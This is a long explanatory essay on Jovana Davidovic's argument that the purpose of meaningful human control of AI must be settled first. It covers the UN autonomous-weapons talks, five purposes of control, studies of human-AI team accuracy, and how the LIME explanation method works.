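# Jovana Davidovic's "On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI"

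## What meaningful human control is and what Davidovic says is missing

Jovana Davidovic's *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) is a short philosophical article about "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments, campaigners and researchers use when they want people to stay in charge of machines that make consequential decisions. Davidovic argues that those who call for such control often don't say what it is for, and that its purpose has to be settled first because it determines how an institution should build the control in.

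"On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI" appeared in the journal Frontiers in Big Data on 9 January 2023. It is a Perspective, a format for a short argued view, and contains no experiment or systematic count of what other authors wrote. Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and is also affiliated with the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. The article belongs to a collection on the ethics of military AI that grew out of a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which helps explain why so many of its examples involve weapons. But its thesis covers any automated decision system, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions, such as a risk score for parole or a program that classifies people in a drone's camera footage as combatants.

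### From a campaign to official texts

Meaningful human control is the demand that humans keep real, not merely formal, control over an AI system. Article 36, a British disarmament organization, brought the phrase into politics in 2013 while campaigning on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the kind of control a soldier has when pressing "fire" at every prompt on a screen.

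The US Department of Defense had chosen different words a few months earlier. Its Directive 3000.09, of November 2012, asks for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Davidovic treats this as the American name for the same idea, which is a bit generous, since diplomats still disagree about the difference. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no way to affect what the weapon does, while "control" at least suggests an ability to intervene.

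Civilian law has its own versions. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, such as facial recognition or software that decides who qualifies for public benefits, call for designs that humans can oversee. Those rules were still a proposal when Davidovic wrote, and became law in 2024 as part of the AI Act. Both laws use their own terms, and Davidovic groups them under "meaningful human control", which is reasonable but puts quite different aims under one label.

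### The wording in the UN talks

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members restrict particular kinds of weapon and decide by consensus. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", and lists measures states should take to provide it. A human in a responsible chain of command has to assess the legal obligations, and commanders have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and there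 must be a way to shut it down in time.

Some states objected even to this. In March 2026, as Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026), the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". At the group's last session, which opened on 31 August, the chair suggested reordering the words to "control and human judgment", so that "human" modifies only "judgment".

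The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows that delegates saw a substantive difference in the change in word order. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old wording, read as a single concept, could imply that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep armed forces within the law. Canada, Greece and Panama preferred the old order but were willing to accept the new one. Bonnie Docherty, who delivered Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had asked states to attach "human" to both nouns.

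The group settled on the new order. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the final report to the treaty's members in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Another United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct human control.

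According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group also cut references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had called the provisions on testing and predictability essential to making human control meaningful in practice. In den Bosch said, however, that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

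There is also no settled answer to what exactly humans should control. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that the final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what a combination of weapons and other components is *capable* of doing together. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the combination that counts as "the weapon" may change from one strike to the next.

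The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate binding rules. Seventy of them were voting members, which is a majority, but the decision required consensus. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that on 20 November the conference extended the expert group's drafting to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate a new protocol, and left the group to recommend whether the text should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The old phrase is still used outside the negotiated text. Two days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* statement (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful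 human control over the use of force".

### The argument that purpose comes first

All this haggling is over how much control humans should have, and of what kind. Davidovic thinks there is an earlier question. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Human control can solve different problems. It might catch a machine's mistakes, or it might make sure that somebody answers for them. (Davidovic names five purposes in all.)
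2. Different problems need different institutional designs, that is, different arrangements of roles, rules, information and authority.
3. Discussions of meaningful human control mostly ask who should exercise it and when. They leave out why.
4. So whoever calls for human control should first state its purpose, and let that settle whether control is needed at all, what shape it takes and what the human has to know.

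The argument depends mostly on its second step, which an example makes plausible. A court might use software to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If the judge is there to catch the software's errors, the court should put the judge wherever tests show the fewest errors, and perhaps keep judges away from the score altogether if they make the predictions worse. But if the judge is there so that the defendant can challenge the score before a person, removing the judge can't be right, however accurate the software gets. A rule that only demanded "meaningful human control" would give the court no way to choose between these arrangements.

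In a footnote, Davidovic leaves open what control itself is. In the narrowest sense, it means that a person presses a button somewhere during each use of the AI. In the broadest, it means oversight of processes, either in the use of the AI or in its production, acquisition and use. In the broad sense, an official who refuses to buy a badly tested system has exercised human control over it without ever seeing it run. Leaving the matter open suits the argument, since a fixed definition would favor some purposes from the start. For example, a definition that required a button press would leave out the defendant who wants to contest a score. But leaving it open also makes the first step of the argument rather easy, because human control will naturally serve many purposes if nearly any rule about AI counts as human control.

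Davidovic sets three other difficulties aside. Scholars disagree about what meaningful human control is. People show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it conflicts with their own judgment. And institutions often buy these systems because they do things humans cannot, so it is unclear how a human could oversee them. Davidovic calls these problems significant and says solving them will be key, but regards the question of purpose as "conceptually primary".

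The ordering is defensible, because how much harm the other problems do depends on the purpose of human control. An overseer who always follows the machine adds nothing to its accuracy, but a court may still use that overseer's signature to decide whom to hold liable, whether or not that would be fair. Still, the problem that comes first conceptually isn't necessarily the hardest or most urgent. An institution can state clearly that its human reviewers are there to catch errors and then find that they can't catch them.

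### Do purposes really go unstated?

The third step, a claim about what other people have written, is the weakest of the four. In the abstract, Davidovic says that discussions "commonly" fail to identify a purpose. In the body, she makes the stronger claim that most discussions address the who and the when "without ever explicitly asking" why. She cites two works for this, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes and a 2018 post by Merel Ekelhof. Two citations hardly establish a pattern, and there are prominent counterexamples, including one in the article itself. In the line Davidovic quotes about the EU proposal, the human overseers have the task of "preventing or minimizing risks", which is a purpose, though a vague one.

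A more serious counterexample is the best-known philosophical account of the subject. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from the worry that when an autonomous system does harm, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. They adapted two conditions from a philosophical theory of the control a person needs to be morally responsible for an action. *Tracking* requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. These conditions make little sense without the "why". A system can meet both even if nobody watches it in real time. Having an operator who can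 switch it off isn't enough for tracing if nobody taught that operator how the system behaves, unless someone else involved in its design or use meets the condition.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini come closer still to what Davidovic says is missing. In work on autonomous weapons from 2020 and 2021, they asked why ethics and law require a human and derived three roles. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an *accountability attractor*, the human secures the conditions for a court to hold someone responsible for a violation. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These roles match fairly closely three of the purposes on Davidovic's list: safety, responsibility and dignity.

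So it is too strong to say that writers in the field do not ask why humans should have control. But Amoroso and Tamburrini do not separate the aims. They hold that proper control over a weapon must let humans play all three roles, and that the amount of control needed varies with the weapon and mission. Davidovic treats the purposes as separable, since an institution may want only one of them, and the arrangement that serves it may be useless for the others. This separation is new, or at least much more explicit than before. So is the range of purposes, which includes some that have little to do with weapons, such as the consent of the people whom a system judges, and one that is openly about appearances. Davidovic also connects the purpose of control to the kind of explanation a human needs from the system, whereas many earlier writers asked for explainable AI in general.

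The UN talks are a different test of the third step, and Davidovic does better on it than one might expect. The draft of December 2025 appears to be another counterexample, because its stated purpose for human judgment and control is compliance with international law, particularly humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). That purpose has even been debated publicly. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that a background paper for the talks discussed human control only as a matter of compliance with humanitarian law and left out human rights law and ethical, humanitarian and security concerns.

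But stating this purpose did not settle when humans should exercise control. In the debate of August and September 2026, Singapore's delegate rejected a proposal that humans keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defense system may have only seconds to respond. The ICRC's delegate held that humanitarian law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Israel's delegate said humans could exercise judgment when designing the weapon, setting its operating limits or deciding to activate it. Panama's delegate gave a different reason for human control, which is that it is hard to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime without it.

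Part of this is ordinary disagreement about what the law demands. But "compliance with the law" also covers separate aims, including sparing civilians, which is a matter of safety, and having somebody to put on trial. The best arrangement for one may not be the best for the other. Davidovic's complaint fits this case if it is restated slightly. The drafters did give a purpose, but it was too broad to design anything from.

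## The five purposes of human control

The first two of Davidovic's five purposes are safety and precision, which she counts as one, and responsibility and accountability. The other three are morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. All five are narrower than "compliance with the law", and each requires something different from the human. She gives most of them only a paragraph, so some of the reasoning here comes from the works she cites and from people who disagree with her.

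### Safety and precision

The most familiar reason to put a human in charge is to prevent mistakes. Davidovic imagines a drone whose software mistakes a carpet for a rocket launcher and classifies the person carrying it as a combatant, so a human has to stop the strike.

For this purpose, a human belongs in the process only if human and machine together do better than the machine alone. This is likely when humans are better at the task (she mentions recognizing objects, "for now"), when the right answer depends on context that is hard to model, or when the surroundings may change unexpectedly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023), a law review article on what regulators want from such humans, gives a good example of context. Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness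 who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can correct it.

Human strengths don't simply add to the machine's, though. Crootof and colleagues call the belief that they do the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realizing it. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. This objection doesn't apply to Davidovic's test, which compares the whole combination with the machine alone and doesn't depend on assumptions about who is better at what.

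But human review can make an automated system more accurate without making it accurate enough to use. Michigan used an automated system to charge people with unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. With a human reviewer, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but even if the reviewers were responsible for the whole improvement, the state might have done better to switch the system off.

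Her claim that we should decide where to place the human by empirical analysis alone also has a problem. Suppose that reviewers at a drone base halve the number of strikes on civilians but let twice as many attackers through. Testing can measure both changes, but whether the base has become safer also depends on how we weigh one kind of error against the other, which is a moral judgment.

### Responsibility and accountability

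Davidovic lists accountability and responsibility together but distinguishes between them. For her, accountability can mean knowing why a decision was A rather than B, so that someone can assess whether the reasons were constitutional, fair or reasonable. Software that explains other software's outputs can sometimes provide this. Responsibility means that a person or institution answers for the outcome. Software can't provide that, because we can't at present hold machines responsible in any meaningful sense. For example, a bank could list the factors behind every loan refusal and still have nobody who answers for an unlawful one.

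Responsibility also comes in several kinds, which Davidovic lists almost without comment. To tell them apart, suppose a target classifier makes an error and a military bombs a farmhouse.

- **Forward-looking legal responsibility** settles in advance who has to prevent such harm or pay for it. She suggests corporate liability as a possible model, so the manufacturer might owe compensation whichever employee made the mistake.
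- **Backward-looking legal responsibility** is for afterwards, when a court wants to punish someone (retributive justice) or have someone make amends to the family (restorative justice).
- **Moral responsibility for blame** falls on whoever acted wrongly and has no excuse, perhaps an officer who knew about the fault and ignored it.
- **Moral liability to defensive harm** concerns whom others may harm to stop a threat. If the neighbors could prevent a second strike only by shooting the operator, would they wrong the operator? On some views they wouldn't, even if the operator had been careful and deserved no blame.
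- **Moral liability to punitive harm** concerns who has lost the moral claim not to suffer punishment, whatever a court decides.

The owner of an AI system can pay compensation without ever having seen it. Blame requires much more, since on some accounts people who could not have known better are not to blame. Davidovic allows even arbitrary assignments of control for the sake of responsibility, provided they are clear. That could work for compensation, but being assigned control on an organization chart does not make someone blameworthy.

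A more basic objection is that responsibility may give no reason to add a human at all. Oimann (2022), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, surveys the dispute over whether highly autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody is responsible. Wood (2024) answers that in almost all cases some people will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This seems right when the deployment was reckless, but it is less convincing when everyone tested the weapon carefully and it failed in a way nobody could foresee.

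Patrick Taylor Smith takes up that harder case in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), published in the same journal collection as Davidovic's paper. A drone clearing a room classifies someone inside as a combatant in a split second and kills them. The drone relies on radar and laser measurements that its commander can't easily interpret, and acts too quickly for the commander to intervene, so it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible. Smith adds that institutions and their technology shape what soldiers perceive and think they can do, and that some values, such as protecting civilians from arbitrary military power, need institutions to secure them. He concludes that in this setting a person is responsible when an institution *fairly* assigns them responsibility.

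The institution can also divide responsibility. The manufacturer might compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers and somebody else faces criminal charges. To find a fair division, Smith borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and asks what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. They would want designers and politicians to share responsibility in case they turned out to be the young lieutenant, but they wouldn't excuse the lieutenant entirely, because they might instead have to answer for the lieutenant's choices. He thinks the lieutenant currently bears too much of the burden. The simulations he has seen, which defense consultants use to test tactics and which indirectly influence what the military buys, contained no civilians.

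This improves on assignments that are merely clear, and it suits Davidovic's idea of spreading responsibility among developers, buyers and users. It works best for legal liability and professional consequences. It is less likely to close the gap in moral blame, though Smith offers it only as a supplement to individual responsibility.

### Morality and dignity

This entry also contains two arguments. The first is that machines lack something that lethal decisions require, such as moral reasoning, so only a human can justify the harm. The second is that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. The first argument would not apply to a machine that could reason morally, but the second still might, because it concerns how the victim is treated rather than how good the decision is.

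According to Davidovic, most accounts hold that dignity requires a human to be the final link in the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) and, in a meaningful sense, the "proximate cause" of the death. An owner who is merely liable for malfunctions does not meet this requirement. She extends the concern to end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources, where leaving the choice to software might be wrong even if it made no difference to safety.

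Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that dignity does not always require this human. He treats dignity as a high moral status that rests at least partly on people's capacity to govern their own lives. An action in a just war respects dignity at a basic level if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. An autonomous weapon therefore respects dignity at this level if it acts as a responsible combatant would.

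Kahn supports this with three cases. In the first, an officer in a just war has to take a position and can send either soldiers who would probably attack civilians or advanced weapons that reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks dignity permits sending the weapons. In the second, taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians, so he thinks dignity requires sending the weapons. In the third, the officer could also send a well-behaved company of soldiers, but the weapons are even better at distinguishing civilians from combatants, so the officer should still send the weapons unless there is some other reason not to.

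Kahn takes seriously the obvious objection that the machine shows contempt for the people it kills, however accurate it is. We wouldn't mind sending a robot to exterminate rats in a derelict building, so sending one to kill soldiers seems to treat them like rats. But he thinks such contempt violates only "non-basic" dignity, while failing to spare civilians violates "basic" dignity, which takes priority. He admits that he asserts this priority "rather dogmatically".

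The trouble is that the two harms fall on different people. Better discrimination protects civilians, while the contempt falls on the combatants, and it was the combatants' dignity that the reply was about. Kahn shows at most that their complaint can be outweighed. Still, that is enough to damage the simple rule that a human must always be the final link. If he is right, contempt may forbid the machine in some situations, but where it would save many civilians the decision depends on testing, much as it does for safety. (In July 2022 he thought there were few if any contexts in which such weapons would consistently discriminate better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.)

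Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, draw the opposite lesson from the prospect of more discriminating machines. They argue that campaigners should put dignity first, because the objection that these weapons can't tell civilians from combatants no longer applies once they can. Sharkey (2018) is more cautious. She agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons do too and advises against relying on dignity alone. A landmine, for example, also kills without any human choosing the victim. Defenders of the dignity objection therefore need to explain what makes AI special or accept that the objection condemns much more than AI.

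### Democratic engagement and consent

For this purpose, the relevant human is the person the system judges, or the public in whose name it operates. Davidovic's example is parole, where we want risk scores to be precise, with low and equal false-alarm rates across racial groups, but might also want them to be transparent enough for prisoners to challenge. People have this control when they understand the process well enough to consent or object. It is valuable mostly because it makes the procedure fair, even if it also catches errors.

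It's fair to doubt that this is control, since a prisoner who disputes a score doesn't run the parole system, and "consent" is an odd word for someone whose alternative may be to stay in prison. Davidovic's broad notion of control, which includes oversight of a process, partly answers the first doubt, but an objection only amounts to oversight if somebody can act on it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at a motor vehicle office who seems open to persuasion but has no authority to override the rules. It also quotes European data protection guidelines that require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. So contesting a score takes two people, one who understands enough to object and one who can change the result, and Davidovic discusses only the first.

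One of the works she cites for this purpose contains a different argument. As Brennan-Marquez and colleagues summarize it, equality requires that the people who make a decision could trade places with the people it affects. Since a judge could be tried in court and a program couldn't, this would be a reason to keep a human judge even if the software's decisions came with perfect explanations. Democratic engagement is a separate purpose, because voters may approve of a risk score that every prisoner opposes.

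### Institutional stability

The last purpose is to give people a reason to trust an institution, and sometimes the *appearance* of human control is enough for that. Davidovic suggests that some self-driving vehicles might keep a human as a backup even when this makes no statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians and society trust the vehicles more. The human only has to be visible and need not control anything. She leaves open whether this is a good reason to keep a human, and says only that where it is the reason, it should guide the design.

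Appearances can have value. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, whom Davidovic cites here, note that American judges must step aside even when they only seem partial, because public faith in the courts depends on judges appearing impartial. They also accept that a care robot might benefit its patients by seeming human. But they are more worried than her brief citation suggests, because a false human presence leads people to expect an appeal that doesn't exist and makes it harder for the public to debate whether to automate the decision at all.

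The visible human may also suffer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which operators took the blame despite having only limited control. Such an operator is a *moral* crumple zone, absorbing blame to protect the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but held that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

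Another case closely resembles Davidovic's example. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever the software was running. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. The driver bore some blame, since she was looking down and may have been watching a video. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which is monitoring a machine that hardly ever needs them.

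Elish doesn't claim that every automated system produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiries had taken place by the time the accidents became public. Operators get blamed when they looked able to intervene, so a human who is there to reassure people is more exposed to blame, because looking able to intervene is their whole job. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns that failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should avoid "scapegoating".

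An institution could reduce the unfairness by promising in advance not to blame its backup driver. But then it would have to admit that the driver can't do much, and pedestrians might stop finding the driver reassuring. Davidovic wants institutions to state the purpose of human control explicitly, but stating this purpose may defeat it. A human who only pretends to be in control is harder to defend than a judge who openly steps aside for the sake of appearances, because the judge deceives nobody.

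### Is the list complete?

Davidovic presents the five purposes as common but not exhaustive. Two months later, Crootof and colleagues published a comparable list of nine human roles, which they also call illustrative. Like Davidovic, they complain that policymakers rarely say what role they want a human to play, which supports her on the point where her own evidence was thin.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Closest of the five purposes |
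|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust to the situation, counter bias | Safety and precision |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Safety and precision |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Accountability; democratic engagement and consent |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Morality and dignity |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Responsibility |
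| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Institutional stability |
| Friction | Slow the system down | None |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | None |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | None |

The law review uses "accountability" to mean roughly what Davidovic calls responsibility. Otherwise the lists agree fairly well, and the last three rows are the more interesting ones. For example, requiring a human to approve every trade would slow down high-frequency trading. One could call that safety, but the design is odd because the human helps by being slow and doesn't need to be good at judging trades.

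Davidovic's list also leaves out protecting jobs, which is a more serious omission because people tend to disguise this purpose. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are there to catch errors. If a hospital accepts that argument without checking it, nobody asks whether better software would do more for the patients. Stating a purpose ought to clear up this sort of confusion.

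Neither list includes compliance with the law of war, the purpose that the UN text names. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) does treat breaches of international law as a separate concern, alongside responsibility and dignity. Much of the law of war would fit under Davidovic's headings, since its aims include safety and legal responsibility, and Kahn's conditions for dignity are close to its rules on targeting. But suppose the law requires a *person* to make certain assessments before an attack. Then a weapon that never hit a civilian, and whose maker would be liable for any failure, could still be unlawful without that person. Davidovic could reply that such a rule must serve one of the five purposes. Perhaps it does, but a commander has to follow the rule either way, and following it requires someone with enough legal knowledge and time to make the assessments.

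The five purposes also overlap somewhat. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker version of the dignity argument, in which the human matters only for what they do, such as considering someone's circumstances or hearing their objection. In that version, dignity is largely covered by safety and the right to contest. Other entries should be split. Davidovic separates purposes because they need different institutional designs, and by that test accountability and responsibility are two purposes, as are moral reasoning and dignity, and democratic engagement and consent, which makes eight in total. Her own 2026 list is shorter. The number hardly matters to her main argument, but it could matter to an institution that uses the list. For example, one that chose "responsibility and accountability" and bought software to explain its decisions would still have nobody to answer for them.

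## How the purpose decides where the human sits and what they must know

Davidovic thinks that once an institution has settled why it wants human control, it can work out where in the system's life cycle that control belongs and what kind of explanation the humans need. The control could belong in design and development, procurement, deployment, or among the people the system affects. She uses the example of the drone, whose software labels a man carrying a carpet as a combatant with a rocket launcher, to show how both answers change with the purpose.

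When the purpose of human control is safety, Davidovic puts the human at the deployment stage, where somebody can look at the picture and stop the strike. When the purpose is dignity, a person is usually needed at the last link in the kill chain. Democratic engagement has to involve the people who live where the drone flies. Responsibility allows more choice about where to put the human, since a military could assign it to the developers, the team that bought the classifier or the commander who launched the drone.

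When the purpose is safety, Davidovic leaves the human's location to testing, which might favor an earlier stage. For example, adding pictures of people carrying carpets, pipes and ladders to the training data might improve every drone at once. The human could also work at a later stage. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision from those who review it afterwards. An auditor who reads the strike logs would be too late to help the man with the carpet, but may still prevent a similar strike.

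Davidovic thinks people who lament that AI can't be fully explainable often ask for more explanation than they need. An operator who cares about safety may only need to know the common ways the classifier fails, so they can tell when not to trust it. Whoever sends the drone to a new region needs facts about the training data, because a classifier that learned from desert footage may do badly in a town. The person accountable for the strike needs grounds for a justified belief, and people who want to challenge the drone's use need reasons they can dispute.

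The table applies this to the drone. Davidovic gives most of the locations and some of the information, and the tests of success are extrapolations from her descriptions.

| Purpose | Where the human sits | What they need to know | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show the least harm, usually in deployment | When the classifier fails, and what data it learned from | Fewer or less serious errors than without the human |
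| Accountability | In an inquiry after the strike | Why the label was "rocket launcher" | The inquiry finds the real basis for the strike and can assess it |
| Responsibility | Anywhere in the life cycle, if the assignment is clear | Enough to justify relying on the classifier | Somebody can fairly answer for the death |
| Dignity | At the last link before the strike | What the man appears to be doing, with time to consider it | A person really made the decision to kill |
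| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected and the public | What the drone targets, and how to object | An objection can change the policy |
| Institutional stability | Somewhere visible | Possibly very little | People trust the institution more |

### Does a reviewer make the drone more accurate?

In an invented example, the classifier judges 1,000 people and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these errors but also overturns 24 correct results, leaving 44 errors. If every error counts the same, the reviewer makes the system less safe. A reviewer may still be needed to protect dignity, despite the four extra errors, because the aim there is for a person to decide.

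This reviewer caught half of the machine's mistakes and spoiled only 2.5% of its 960 correct results, which doesn't sound careless, but there were far more correct results to spoil than mistakes to catch. The problem grows as the machine improves. If it made only 10 errors, a reviewer with the same rates would fix 5 and add about 25, tripling the total to about 30.

The total also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people carry launchers and the rest are civilians. The classifier's 40 errors are 10 missed launchers and 30 wrongly flagged civilians. If the reviewer can only veto strikes, the 20 corrections all spare civilians and the 24 mistakes all let attackers go. Total errors still rise to 44, but the number of civilians struck falls from 30 to 10. A military that cares mostly about civilians might keep this reviewer. But it should first check whether a more cautious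 classifier would do just as well, because the reviewer vetoes 20 of the 30 wrong strikes and 24 of the 40 right ones, which is barely better than vetoing at random.

Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied too much between experiments for us to predict from the average what would happen at a particular drone base.

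The same three researchers published an earlier meta-analysis in 2024, which is probably more relevant to the drone because it covered mostly non-generative AI. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when the human was better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than the human alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The second result is directly relevant to Davidovic's question of whether human and machine together outperform the machine. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, like the drone reviewer's, while there were gains in creating content. It also notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. So a reviewer's value probably depends on whether people are still better than the software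 at telling carpets from launchers.

The point at which the human enters the decision also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual arrangement, the AI gives advice and a human decides. In the other, a human and the AI judge separately, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. The second arrangement was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points, although it needed the extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI correctly contradicted a view people had already formed, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers, who didn't see the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of such cases.

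The tiebreaking arrangement did better than ordinary advice overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, as the drone's AI is about the carpet, tiebreaking did almost 12 points worse. A military that mainly wants to avoid killing civilians therefore can't choose between the two by average accuracy.

Two other groups of researchers ran experiments with military themes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people aerial images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then asked them to recall which symbol one of the images had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second 67.3%. Their accuracy, initially 72.1% and 65.0%, fell to 53.8% and 41.3% in the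 trials where the robot disagreed. Each image appeared for less than a second, so people had good reason to doubt their memories. The researchers also didn't intend the task to resemble real targeting.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point an aircraft-recognition task and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. But the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. The cadets' training may explain the first difference, although the public took the test three years before the cadets did. The training made no visible difference to how often they rejected correct advice, which is the mistake that made the invented reviewer harmful.

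### How LIME explains a label, and how it can mislead

When the purpose is accountability, the human may be an investigator who wants to know why the classifier's label was "rocket launcher". Davidovic suggests that software such as LIME can sometimes answer this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single output of any classifier without looking inside it. For the picture of the man with the carpet, it would work like this:

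1. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. One patch might cover the carpet and another the man's legs.
2. It makes many copies of the picture (1,000 by default) and hides a random selection of patches in each, usually by painting them over with their average color.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for "rocket launcher".
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
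5. It fits a simple formula to the scores: score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and so on. It picks the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and the rest to make the weighted sum of the squared differences between the formula and the classifier's scores as small as possible.
6. It highlights the patches with the largest positive w.

If step 4 weights all the copies about equally, each w is the average score when the patch is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. This follows from a result in Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* If the score averages 0.75 with the carpet visible and 0.20 with it hidden, the carpet patch gets a weight of 0.55. If the legs get only 0.05, the investigator has some reason to think that the carpet caused the label.

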